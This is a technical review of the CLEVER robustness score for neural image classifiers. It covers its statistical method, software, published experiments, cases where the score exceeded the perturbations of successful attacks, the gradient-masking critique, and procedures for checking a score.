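| Target class | ℓ1 score | ℓ2 score | ℓ∞ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptarmigan (runner-up) | 0.993 | 0.132 | 0.0006 |
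| Pay-phone (random) | 4.654 | 0.612 | 0.0024 |
| Chickadee (least likely) | 8.139 | 0.644 | 0.0029 |

In ℓ2, the runner-up's score is less than a quarter of the other two. Its ℓ∞ score corresponds to about a sixth of one step on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. Using the runner-up's score in place of the lowest score across all classes can only overestimate that lowest score, because some other class may score lower than the runner-up.

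#### The number of batches and their size

A larger N_s, the number of draws behind each maximum, brings the distribution of the maxima closer to one of the theorem's three limiting shapes. A larger N_b provides more maxima for the fit, which reduces random variation in the estimated end point.

The paper uses N_b = 500 and N_s = 1,024. Weng and colleagues also tried 50, 100 and 250 batches and found that 50 or 100 usually gave a reasonably accurate score. One exception was an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, units whose output has both a lower and an upper limit. Its score kept changing as they added batches.

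The suggested procedure starts with a small N_b and doubles it until the score stays roughly the same. This is a sensible way to control the variation between runs, which the GitHub page describes as slight. But it can't reveal a systematic error. If no batch includes a point from the steepest part of the region, the score can settle on a value that is too high.

### Testing the fit

Weng and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the reverse Weibull family fits the batch maxima. Its statistic D is the largest gap, at any value y, between the share of observed maxima that are at most y and the share that the fitted curve predicts. A larger D gives a smaller p-value, and they rejected the fit when the p-value was 0.05 or less. With 500 maxima, the standard threshold for D is about 0.06, so a curve can differ from the observed share by up to about six percentage points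 at any value and still pass.

The test covered 11 networks, each with three target classes and two norms, for a total of 66 combinations. Every fit passed in 40 of these combinations. The lowest pass rate was 93.3%, for the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs when the target was the least likely class and the norm was ℓ2. For the other ten networks, at least 98% of the fits passed in every combination.

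Weng and colleagues conclude that the fitted end point is a good estimate of L. The pass rates show that the curve usually matches the observed maxima, but they are weaker evidence for the end point, which lies beyond all of the data. The test is also lenient here because Weng and colleagues fitted the parameters to the same maxima that they then tested, which makes D smaller and passes more likely. If the parameters had been fixed in advance, the test would have rejected even a correct distribution 5% of the time.

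### Running time

With the paper's settings, each image and target class requires 500 × 1,024 = 512,000 gradients. Weng and colleagues timed one batch of 1,024 gradients for three ImageNet networks on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. The other columns are multiples of those times.

| Network | One batch | 50 batches | 500 batches | 500 batches for all 999 rival classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
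| MobileNet | 2.9 s | 2.4 min | 24 min | 17 days |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 s | 4.2 min | 42 min | 29 days |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 s | 7.4 min | 74 min | 51 days |

"Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks: An Extreme Value Theory Approach" describes this computation as feasible for large networks, and it clearly is for a targeted score of one image. The paper's ImageNet evaluation covered 100 images with three targets each. For ResNet-50, that would take nearly nine days on one such card with 500 batches, or less than a day with 50. Newer hardware shortens these times, and several processors can share the batches because they are independent.

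An untargeted score takes more computation when there are more classes. Reusing the same random points for every target saves little, because the program must still compute the gradient of every logit at each point. For ResNet-50, an untargeted score for a single image would take almost three days even with 50 batches.

The running time depends mainly on how long it takes to compute one gradient, which is reasonably fast for any network that can be trained by backpropagation. This is why CLEVER could handle ImageNet networks in 2018, when formal verification tools could handle only very small ones.

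### Software

The official CLEVER code splits the work between two programs. One collects the gradient norms and saves them to disk, and the other fits the distribution and prints average scores for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. An analyst can therefore repeat the fit without recalculating the gradients. The repository includes 18 ImageNet models and, since August 2018, the second-order version of the score.

The CLEVER code also supports networks that compress an image or reduce its colour depth before classifying it. It replaces these steps with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients, as Athalye and his co-authors did in their attacks. According to the GitHub page, users should expect roughly the same score with and without these steps, because the steps do not make the underlying network more robust.

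This code shows little sign of maintenance. The authors tested it with TensorFlow 1.3 to 1.5, versions of a machine-learning framework from 2017 and early 2018, and the latest news item on the page is from October 2018. At IBM's request, they moved the project to an IBM repository and aimed to keep both copies synchronized.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the library that Nicolae and colleagues describe, offers a more recent version. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* documentation lists one function for targeted scores, `clever_t`, and one for untargeted scores, `clever_u`. Each takes a single input and supports the same three norms. The settings have different names in the two packages:

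| Setting | Authors' code | ART | Value in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of batches, N_b | `-i` | `nb_batches` | 500 |
| Points per batch, N_s | `-N` | `batch_size` | 1,024 |

A user who follows the label in the paper's listing and enters 500 as ART's `batch_size` would set the wrong parameter.

Another ART setting, `pool_factor`, sets the size of a pool of random points as a multiple of the batch size. The default is 10, so with 1,024 points per batch, the pool holds 10,240 points. If all 500 batches come from this pool, they contain at most 10,240 different points, compared with 512,000 in the original algorithm. The steepest point in the pool would appear in about a tenth of the batches, so roughly 50 of the 500 maxima would be identical, although the fit assumes independent draws.

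Setting `pool_factor` to 500 makes the pool as large as the original sample but needs much more memory. In single precision, 512,000 points take about 6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 images and about 308 gigabytes for ImageNet images at the size Weng and colleagues used.

ART still has many users, but its development has slowed. The *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page on the download tracker pepy.tech lists 7 July 2025 as the release date of the latest version, 1.20.1. It shows nearly 28,000 downloads, including automated ones, over 30 days in mid-2026. Two automated trackers give conflicting accounts of whether the project is maintained. In May 2026, Beam rated it as not actively maintained and dated the last code change to November 2025. In June 2026, OpenTrain recommended it as the strongest maintained implementation and dated the last update to December 2025.

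ART 1.20.0 removed support for TensorFlow 1, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*, so models prepared for the original CLEVER code need converting before they can be used with current versions of ART. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists a critical security flaw in all versions up to 1.20.1. A component that loads models for robustness evaluation on Kubeflow, a platform for running machine-learning jobs, accepts files that can contain arbitrary Python objects. The flaw is not in the CLEVER functions, but users of that component should load only model files from trusted sources.

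## What the 2018 experiments found

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER by comparing its scores with the sizes of the perturbations that two attacks needed on the same images. A valid lower bound can't be larger than the perturbation in a successful attack, so the comparison can show that a score is too high, but it can't confirm that a lower score is a valid bound.

Since 2018, researchers have developed stronger attacks, such as AutoAttack, and methods that prove lower bounds instead of estimating them. Stronger attacks could only reduce the smallest distortions found in 2018, so any CLEVER score that exceeded those distortions is still too high.

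### Eleven networks and two attacks

The study covered three ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet) and four types of smaller network, each trained once on MNIST and once on CIFAR-10:

- a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer
- a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN)
- the same CNN with defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the class probabilities that an earlier network produced
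- the same CNN with bounded ReLUs, which cap each unit's output

Weng and colleagues computed targeted scores for the least likely, random and runner-up classes, using 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. They computed untargeted scores on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They skipped any image the network misclassified.

The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack minimises the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation plus a penalty that disappears once the target class has the highest logit. The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) limits the ℓ∞ length of the perturbation. At each step it moves every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Weng and colleagues ran it on each image with eight limits between 0.01 and 1 and kept the smallest resulting distortion. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

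Neither attack always came close to the minimum. On the distilled CIFAR-10 network with least-likely targets, the CW perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 2.065, while those from I-FGSM averaged 1.540. On MobileNet with runner-up targets, the I-FGSM perturbations were larger, with an average ℓ∞ size of 0.010 against 0.006 for CW, probably because the lowest limit I-FGSM could use was 0.01.

### What a gap between score and attack can mean

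Most average scores were below the attack distortions, by very different amounts. These are ℓ2 averages:

| Network | Target | CLEVER score | CW distortion | Score as a share of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN | Untargeted | 0.721 | 1.500 | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN | Untargeted | 0.072 | 0.195 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 MLP | Untargeted | 0.219 | 0.253 | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 0.299 | 0.647 | 46% |
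| MobileNet | Random | 0.439 | 0.603 | 73% |
| Inception-v3 | Random | 0.466 | 0.595 | 78% |

The gaps were wider in ℓ∞. For ResNet-50 with random targets, the average score was 0.002 and the average I-FGSM distortion 0.012.

Weng and colleagues took the small ℓ2 gaps as a sign that the CW attack was close to optimal. They suggested that a large gap may mean that a more effective attack exists, but a large gap can also arise because the bound is loose. A small gap is evidence that the attack is close to optimal only if the score is a lower bound, because a score that is too high can be close to the attack distortion even when adversarial examples with much smaller distortion exist.

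For very small networks, the exact minimum can settle which explanation is right. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, computed it with Reluplex, a complete verifier, for 100 MNIST images with random targets. For a two-layer network with 20 units per layer, the averages in ℓ∞ were:

- 0.032 for the best proven lower bound
- 0.043 for the CLEVER score
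- 0.078 for the exact minimum
- 0.081 for the best attack

The attack found a distortion within 4% of the exact minimum, so no attack could have done much better. More than nine-tenths of the gap between the score and the attack therefore came from the low score. In the three-layer network, the low score accounted for about 70% of the gap. In both networks, the average score was a little over half the exact minimum.

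This check isn't available for larger networks. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 units per layer, the same paper gives an average proven bound of 0.0013, an average CLEVER score of 0.011 and an average attack distortion of 0.022. The true minimum could be above or below the CLEVER score.

### An older estimator that failed

For comparison, Weng and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant with Wood and Zhang's older method, which relies on the largest slopes between pairs of sampled points. The resulting radii were useless as lower bounds because, for all eight small networks, all three targets and both norms, the average radius was larger than the average distortion from either attack.

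On the MNIST CNN with least-likely targets, the slope method gave an average ℓ2 radius of 9.947, while the CW attack succeeded at 2.377. With bounded ReLUs, the slope method's average was 52.058. One of its ℓ∞ averages was 5.327, although no pixel value can change by more than 1.

The slope method fails because two random points give the slope in only one random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the margin barely changes along it. Random noise is a weak attack for the same reason. The typical ℓ2 slope is smaller than the gradient norm by a factor of about √d, which is 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10. The largest of many slopes is closer to the gradient norm, but dimension still has an effect. For the undefended CNNs, the slope method's ℓ2 radii were about 8 times the CLEVER scores on MNIST and about 17 times on CIFAR-10.

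### Scores that were too high

CLEVER did much better than the slope method, but some of its averages were also impossible for a lower bound. Weng and colleagues say only that the scores were smaller than the attack distortions "in most cases". Of the 66 targeted averages, six were larger than the average distortion from the more successful attack:

| Network | Target | Norm | CLEVER score | Attack distortion |
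|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN, bounded ReLU | Least likely | ℓ2 | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST CNN, bounded ReLU | Random | ℓ2 | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| MNIST CNN, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | ℓ2 | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| MNIST MLP | Runner-up | ℓ2 | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| CIFAR-10 MLP | Runner-up | ℓ2 | 0.599 | 0.262 |
| CIFAR-10 MLP | Runner-up | ℓ∞ | 0.014 | 0.013 |

If the average score is larger than the average distortion for the same images, at least one image has a score above the size of a known adversarial example. Weak attacks can't explain this, because a stronger attack would make the discrepancy larger.

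For the CIFAR-10 MLP, the CLEVER score was far too high for the easiest target, the runner-up class. The average CW distortion fell from 1.123 for the least likely class to 0.673 for a random class and 0.262 for the runner-up, while the CLEVER scores hardly changed, at 0.620, 0.597 and 0.599. Every reverse Weibull fit for this network had passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so a good fit to the sampled maxima did not prevent a score more than twice the attack distortion.

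Averages can also hide errors on individual images. The average ℓ2 scores for all three ImageNet networks were below the CW distortions, but this is the share of images whose own score was higher:

| Network | Least likely | Random | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |

Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was fairly small for the Inception-v3 images. A small excess matters less if the score is used as a rough measure, but any excess would make a certificate false. The true error rates may also be higher than these percentages, because a score can be above the minimum distortion but below the distortion the attack found. In ℓ∞, no score for an ImageNet image exceeded the attack distortion, but this was an easier test because the average attack distortions were several times larger than the scores.

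Goodfellow (2018) stated the general objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His paper concerns one cause of overestimation, but the figures published by Weng and colleagues are enough to show that overestimates occurred in practice. Those figures do not support a guarantee for any individual image, even for networks whose average score was well below the attack distortion.

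### Did the defences make the networks more robust?

The abstract of the 2018 paper states that networks with defensive distillation or bounded ReLUs "indeed achieve better CLEVER scores". The text adds that the CIFAR-10 network with bounded ReLUs was an exception, and concludes from the scores that the other defended networks were more resilient. The attacks often disagreed:

| Defence | Target and norm | CLEVER score, before → after | Attack distortion, before → after |
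|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded ReLU, MNIST | Least likely, ℓ2 | 1.257 → 3.312 | 2.377 → 2.349 (CW) |
| Bounded ReLU, MNIST | Untargeted, ℓ2 | 0.721 → 0.833 | 1.500 → 1.337 (CW) |
| Bounded ReLU, CIFAR-10 | Random, ℓ2 | 0.146 → 0.103 | 0.372 → 0.303 (CW) |
| Distillation, MNIST | Runner-up, ℓ∞ | 0.070 → 0.091 | 0.211 → 0.165 (I-FGSM) |
| Distillation, CIFAR-10 | Random, ℓ2 | 0.146 → 0.307 | 0.372 → 0.624 (CW) |

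A defence could raise the score without changing the attack distortion, either by removing the smallest adversarial examples but leaving those that the attack finds, or by making the network smoother so that the bound becomes tighter. Neither explanation works for the first row, where the score rose by 163% and ended up above the distortion of successful attacks, so at least part of that increase was an error in the estimate.

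Independent tests had already cast doubt on bounded ReLUs. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt the defence from its published description and attacked it with random targets on the first 1,000 test images. Bounded ReLUs alone raised the average ℓ2 distortion from 2.04 to 2.14 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded every time. These networks differ from those in the CLEVER study, but increases of about 5% and 4% do not support a CLEVER score that more than doubled.

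The evidence for distillation is more mixed. On CIFAR-10, scores and attack distortions both rose for all three targets. On MNIST, both rose in ℓ2, but in ℓ∞ the scores rose while the I-FGSM distortions fell. I-FGSM also needed 500 steps instead of 50 to succeed every time on the distilled MNIST network. That is consistent with gradient masking. In their follow-up paper, Weng and colleagues list distillation as a masking technique that attackers can bypass by using the logits.

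Proven bounds suggest that any benefit from distillation was modest. In their paper on certified bounds, Weng and colleagues compared three-layer MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer, using random targets and the ℓ∞ norm. The average certified radius was 0.022 without a defence, 0.038 with distillation and 0.173 with adversarial training. These figures don't measure the change in robustness exactly, because a defence can also make a network easier to verify.

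### Using the scores to rank networks

An estimate that is sometimes too high could still be useful for ranking networks, provided that its errors are similar across them. Weng and colleagues conclude that CLEVER matches the robustness indicated by attacks. One way to check this is to take every pair of networks trained on the same dataset and ask whether the average CLEVER score and the average CW distortion favour the same one. In ℓ2, across the three targets, they agree in:

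- 16 of 18 comparisons on CIFAR-10
- 7 of 18 on MNIST
- 4 of 9 on ImageNet

Guessing would give agreement about half the time. The CIFAR-10 result is strong, but the MNIST result is worse than chance, largely because of the inflated scores with bounded ReLUs. With random targets on ImageNet, CLEVER and the CW attack rank the three networks in exactly opposite orders. The CW attack needed the largest perturbations for ResNet-50 and the smallest for Inception-v3, while CLEVER scored Inception-v3 highest and ResNet-50 lowest. But the three CW averages are close together, so their order may be partly due to chance.

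Image size also complicates the ImageNet comparison. Inception-v3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, and the other two networks take 224 by 224. An equal change to every pixel has an ℓ2 norm about a third larger on the larger image. For this reason, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) divided ℓ2 distortions by the number of pixels when they tested 18 ImageNet networks in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* The 2018 CLEVER paper reports no such adjustment. If it used the normal image sizes, correcting for the difference of a third would be enough to put Inception-v3 below MobileNet on the random-target score.

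A larger, more recent test found CLEVER more useful for ranking classifiers. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared its rankings with those from a 50-step PGD attack, using ten unlabelled public images at a time. The two rankings agreed on 81% of pairs on average across three groups of image classifiers, including some built on vision-language models. Agreement was highest, at 87% to 89%, for 13 conventional networks tested in ℓ2. It was only about 43% for five large vision-language models that answer questions about images in free text. CLEVER needs a margin between fixed classes, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt it for these models.

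## How a CLEVER score can mislead, and how to check it

Some of the 2018 scores were larger than the perturbations in successful attacks. A score can be that high only if the estimate of L, the steepest slope of the margin in the region, is too low. This can happen because the computed gradients are uninformative, or because the margin is steep in places that were not sampled.

### A staircase with no gradient

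Goodfellow's objection concerns uninformative gradients. He takes an ordinary, undefended classifier and puts a rounding step in front of it:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

The function h rounds every pixel value up to the next of c evenly spaced levels. With c = 255, the classifier still receives images at the usual 8-bit precision, so its decisions hardly change and an attacker needs a perturbation of about the same size as before. But h is flat between its jumps, so the gradient of the combined network is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant, and the score rises to the cap R.

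A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theorem behind CLEVER does not cover this network. Goodfellow replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous, so the theorem applies. As the ramps get narrower, the chance that any of a fixed number of samples lands on one approaches zero.

The ramps have to be extremely narrow for this to work on images. In Goodfellow's illustration they are a fifth as wide as a step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so at a random point about 614 coordinates would lie on a ramp, where the slope is five times as steep. The ℓ2 gradient norm would be roughly 2.2 times that of the undefended network, which would lower the score. To keep the chance of hitting any ramp below 1% over 512,000 samples, the ramps could fill only about six trillionths of each step. A ramp that narrow is much smaller than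 the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers, so single-precision arithmetic turns it back into a jump.

Rounding can also remove gradients unintentionally. A sigmoid unit computes s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and its slope is s(1 − s). In single precision, s rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 17, so the computed slope becomes zero. Goodfellow notes that this kind of saturation had already interfered with attacks on a defended network. Verification tools can account for rounding errors in their bounds, but CLEVER does not.

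His most practical complaint is that users get no warning when CLEVER's assumptions fail. He accepts that a user who knows what is removing the gradients may be able to fix the problem, for instance by taking out the staircase, and then get a reasonable estimate. A user who doesn't know sees only a high score, which a robust network could also produce.

### The authors' reply

In their follow-up paper, Weng and colleagues argue that these concerns "can be safely eliminated". They make four points:

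- CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax function at the output does not affect it.
- The samples are spread around the input, so they are likely to escape a small area of masked gradients.
- CLEVER is a tool for designers with full (white-box) access to the network, who know about any rounding step.
- For such a step, the designer can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the technique that Athalye and his co-authors developed for attacks.

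The BPDA version of CLEVER draws a point x as usual and passes it through the step to get h(x). It then computes the gradient of the rest of the network at h(x) and uses this as the gradient at x, as if h left its input unchanged.

Weng and colleagues tested this on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet network, with 100 validation images and 200 batches of 1,024 points. One transformation reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 by setting the lower five to zero. The other was JPEG compression at 75% quality. These are the average ℓ2 scores:

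| Transformation | Runner-up | Random target | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

Neither transformation raised the score, although both mask gradients. In fact, all six scores fell, by between 19% and 28%.

The experiment shows that BPDA stops a known masking step from inflating the score. The theorem's guarantee still does not hold, because the rounding step h can turn a small change into a large one. For example, a classifier might have a single pixel on the 0–255 scale and a margin of 50 minus the pixel value it receives. The 3-bit step turns a pixel value of 63 into 32, so the margin is 18. Since the slope is 1, the BPDA score is also 18. But if the pixel rises from 63 to 64, the classifier receives 64 and the margin drops to −14. A change of 1 alters the decision,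 even though the slope was exactly right, because the score describes the classifier without the rounding step, at the rounded image.

The other points in the reply are only partly convincing. Using logits bypasses the softmax function at the output, but Goodfellow was writing about sigmoid units anywhere in the network. Weng and colleagues also attribute his concerns to a black-box setting, in which an attacker estimates gradients from small differences between outputs. His paper does not mention that setting, and backpropagation through a staircase function also gives a gradient of zero.

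Both sides agree that a designer can handle a masking step they know about. The reply includes no method for finding an unknown one, and BPDA cannot help when every computed gradient is correct but the steep region is away from the points where the gradients were computed.

### A steep region that the samples miss

The following network is an invented example, and its figures come from direct calculation, not from a published experiment. Its input has 3,072 coordinates, like a CIFAR-10 image, and perturbations are measured in ℓ2. Let t be the distance that a perturbation moves the input in one fixed direction. The margin is

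g = 2 − 0.4t − 10·ReLU(t − 1).

The margin starts at 2 and falls by 0.4 per unit of distance t. Beyond t = 1, a single neuron becomes active and makes it fall by a further 10 per unit. The margin reaches zero when 10.4t = 12, so the decision changes at a distance of about 1.15.

CLEVER with R = 5 draws points from a ball of radius 5. Almost all of them are nearly 5 away from the input, but that distance is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so a typical point moves only about 0.09 in any one direction. Only around one point in 5 × 10²⁸ has t above 1, so the chance that any of 512,000 points activates the neuron is practically zero. Every sampled gradient norm is therefore 0.4, and the score is 2/0.4 = 5, more than four times the true distance.

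More samples would not fix the error, and every gradient is nonzero and correct. A simple attack would expose the error immediately, because the gradient at the input points in the harmful direction.

A small change to the example removes that safeguard as well. Suppose the neuron responds to movement in a second direction, perpendicular to the first. The smallest harmful perturbation is now about 1.2 long and almost entirely in the second direction. The neuron is inactive at the input and at practically every random starting point, so it doesn't affect the gradient there. An attack that follows the gradient moves in the first direction and changes the decision at a distance of 5, which is exactly the CLEVER score. An analyst who took this agreement as confirmation would overestimate the distance to the nearest harmful perturbation by a factor of about four.

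A short proof avoids the error in both versions. A perturbation of length at most 1 moves the input by at most 1 in any direction, so the neuron stays inactive throughout the ball of radius 1 around the input. The slope there is 0.4, and the theorem certifies a radius of 1.

The example shows that such a large error is possible, but not how often one occurs. Trained networks have many neurons that become active at different distances, so a sudden 26-fold increase in slope may be rare. Comparisons with exact Lipschitz constants are better evidence of how large the errors are in practice.

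### What the sampled maxima can reveal

The reverse Weibull fit could make up for missing the steepest points, but only if the sampled maxima contain information about them.

Theorem D.1 gives a reason to doubt CLEVER scores for ReLU networks. In it, Weng and colleagues show that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. Its cumulative distribution is therefore piecewise constant, although they call it piecewise linear. The same is true of deeper ReLU networks.

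Such a distribution has no smooth extreme value limit. Let p be the probability of drawing the largest value, L. The probability that n draws are all below L is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, while the probability that they are all at or below L is always 1. However one shifts and rescales the maxima, the limiting distribution can only jump from 0 to 1 at a single value, a case that the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem excludes.

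The size of p determines how much this matters. If p is well above 1 in 1,024, nearly every batch contains L and no extrapolation is needed. If p is far below 1 in 512,000, the sample almost certainly misses L, so the fit depends only on smaller values, which may contain no information about L. In the invented network, for example, a curve fitted to norms of 0.4 could not show that a norm of 10.4 exists.

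This problem cannot explain every overestimate. The CIFAR-10 MLP with the inflated runner-up score used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, so its gradient norm could vary continuously.

If gradient norms have a continuous distribution, their maxima may still follow the Gumbel family even though the norms have an upper limit. *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* (2013) proposes a separate estimator of the upper limit for that case.

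Even when the reverse Weibull family is correct, very different end points can fit the same data. Compare two curves:

- one with end point 10, scale 5 and shape 10
- one with end point 15, scale 10 and shape 20

The predicted share of maxima below any given value differs by at most about 1.3 percentage points between L = 10 and L = 15. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test accepts gaps of up to about six points here, so it can't distinguish the two. Choosing the wrong one changes the score by a third or a half, depending on which is correct.

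Weng and colleagues tested the curve on the same maxima they used to fit it, which is a well-known mistake in statistics. Zeimbekakis, Schifano and Yan (2024) remark in *On Misuses of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test for One-Sample Goodness-of-Fit* that researchers have "discovered" several times that this makes the test too conservative, meaning that it rejects too rarely. The paper also lists using the test on discrete data as an error.

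*On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics* (Capasso, Alessi and colleagues, 2008) gives a simple example in which the mistake can have a dramatic effect that does not disappear as the sample grows. Its remedy is to simulate many datasets from the fitted distribution and fit the parameters again for each one. Comparing each dataset with its own fitted curve then shows how large a gap chance alone produces.

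For a normal distribution with a fitted mean and variance, the correct 5% threshold with 500 observations is about 0.04 instead of 0.06. Even 0.04 is three times the largest difference between the two curves above. A corrected test would be better at detecting a poor fit to the maxima, but it still would not show that the end point is accurate.

### Comparisons with exact Lipschitz constants

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, measured CLEVER's error directly. Their method, LipMIP, represents each ReLU with a variable that is 0 when the unit is inactive and 1 when active. It encodes both the network's calculation and the backpropagation of its gradient as constraints on these variables. A mixed-integer programming solver, which handles both whole-number and continuous variables, then finds the largest gradient norm in the region.

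The running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee an approximation for every ReLU network, even if the permitted error factor grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

They compared several methods on two kinds of small network. The first kind distinguished the MNIST digits 1 and 7 and had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units. Its region was an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1. The second kind had ten inputs and used synthetic data, and its region was the unit hypercube. The table gives the error in L and the resulting error in the radius, calculated by dividing the margin by L and ignoring the cap at R.

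| Method | Error in L, MNIST | Error in radius, MNIST | Error in L, synthetic | Error in radius, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest randomly sampled norm | −42% | +72% | −33% | +49% |
| CLEVER | −37% | +59% | +28% | −22% |
| LipLP (proven bound) | +39% | −28% | +362% | −78% |
| FastLip (proven bound) | +63% | −39% | +388% | −80% |

On MNIST, the extreme value fit recovered little of what plain sampling missed, and the radius was still 59% too large. On the synthetic data, the fitted end point was above the true L, which makes the radius too small but safe. Because the two errors have opposite signs, multiplying every score by a fixed safety factor would not reliably correct them.

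CLEVER was also slow in this comparison. It took about 21 seconds on the MNIST networks, while LipLP took 0.2 seconds and FastLip took 0.002. LipMIP, the exact calculation, took 69 seconds on average, so there is little reason to use an estimate for networks this small. On networks too large for LipMIP, nobody can measure CLEVER's error in this way.

Jordan and Dimakis also tracked several estimators while a network trained on synthetic data. The estimators' absolute errors grew as training continued, so an estimator's accuracy on an untrained network is weak evidence that it will be accurate on the trained one.

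A later comparison was more favourable to CLEVER on average. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) computed guaranteed intervals for L with arithmetic that accounts for rounding errors. They applied their method and CLEVER to single-input networks at different stages of training. CLEVER usually underestimated L slightly, with an average error of about −1%. Random samples cover a one-dimensional interval well, so this result is weak evidence of how accurate CLEVER is on images.

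CLEVER produced outliers even in one dimension. For a network with 3,000 neurons, it estimated L at about 127 after 251 rounds of training, while the guaranteed interval put L at 2.45. Overestimating L does not produce an unsafe score, but this error would have falsely indicated a sudden collapse to anyone tracking the network's robustness during training.

Zhou and colleagues also found errors in tools that are supposed to be exact. They built a two-input network and chose a region only 10⁻⁷ in radius, where two ReLUs switch on or off. CLEVER's estimate was 13% too low, but rounding errors made the results from LipMIP and two other theoretically sound methods 87% too low. The errors shrank as the region grew and were negligible on an MNIST network. A reference value is therefore fully reliable only if the software that computes it also accounts for rounding.

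Newer research offers better reference values. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes proven upper bounds on L for regions with radii from 1/2 down to 1/256. It does this for two networks, one trained conventionally and one trained to have small derivatives, and compares the bounds with the networks' failure rates under attacks of the same size. The bounds and the failure rates were broadly consistent. This shows that a proven bound can also serve as a practical indicator of robustness, although the comparison did not test CLEVER.

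Descriptions of CLEVER in other papers can also mislead. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) introduces it as an example of research on tighter upper bounds for L, although CLEVER only estimates L. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists Lipschitz estimation by extreme value theory under "statistical guarantees". It defines these as guarantees with a quantitative bound on the error, but CLEVER does not provide such a bound.

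### Checking a score

#### Change the sampling settings

The check that takes the least computation is to repeat the calculation with new random points and then double the number of batches, as Weng and colleagues suggest. Repeating the run may also expose an outlier like the one Zhou and colleagues found.

The next step is to vary R. If the score falls sharply when R increases, the larger region contains steeper slopes. The earlier score may still be right, because those slopes may lie outside the smaller region, but the drop is a reason to look more closely.

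In the invented network, doubling R once would seem to confirm the false score, because the score is 5 at both R = 5 and R = 10. Doubling R again, to 20, reveals the error. About one point in 370 then activates the neuron, and the score drops below 0.2.

#### Look for missing gradients

The program should record how many of the sampled gradients are exactly zero. Some zeros are legitimate, because a ReLU network can be flat in places. If nearly all of them are zero, the likely causes are a rounding step, saturated units or probabilities used in place of logits. Repeating the calculation in double precision can show whether numerical rounding is responsible.

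A further test needs only the margins at the sampled points. By the definition of L, the margins at two points cannot differ by more than L times the distance between them. If any pair breaks this limit for the estimated L, the estimate is too low. On Goodfellow's staircase network, every gradient is zero but the margins differ from point to point, so the test detects that the estimate is too low. The test is much less sensitive to smaller errors, because random pairs rarely line up with the steepest direction.

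#### Attack the network below the score

The analyst should then run strong, current attacks with a size limit just below the score, using the same norm. AutoAttack is a reasonable start because it includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. If the network has a step known to mask gradients, the attacks should use BPDA or another method designed for that step.

If an adversarial example is closer to the image than an untargeted CLEVER score, that score is not a valid lower bound for the image. A targeted score concerns only one rival class, so disproving it requires a point within the score's radius where that class has a higher logit than the original class.

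The successful attack also gives a lower bound on L. If the margin falls from 2 to zero over a distance of 1.15, L must be at least 2/1.15, or about 1.7, which is above the estimate of 0.4 for the invented network. Raising the estimate to 1.7 would still not make the score safe, because the true value is 10.4.

Even if every attack fails, the score remains unproven, because CLEVER and gradient-based attacks can miss the same region, as in the version of the example with two perpendicular directions.

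#### Compare with a proven bound

For a large network, the last check is to train a smaller one in the same way on the same data, then compute a CLEVER score and a proven bound for the same images. A score above the proven bound isn't necessarily wrong, because the bound may be loose. An exact value of L or of the minimum adversarial distortion can show that a score is wrong, so the smaller network should be small enough for a complete method.

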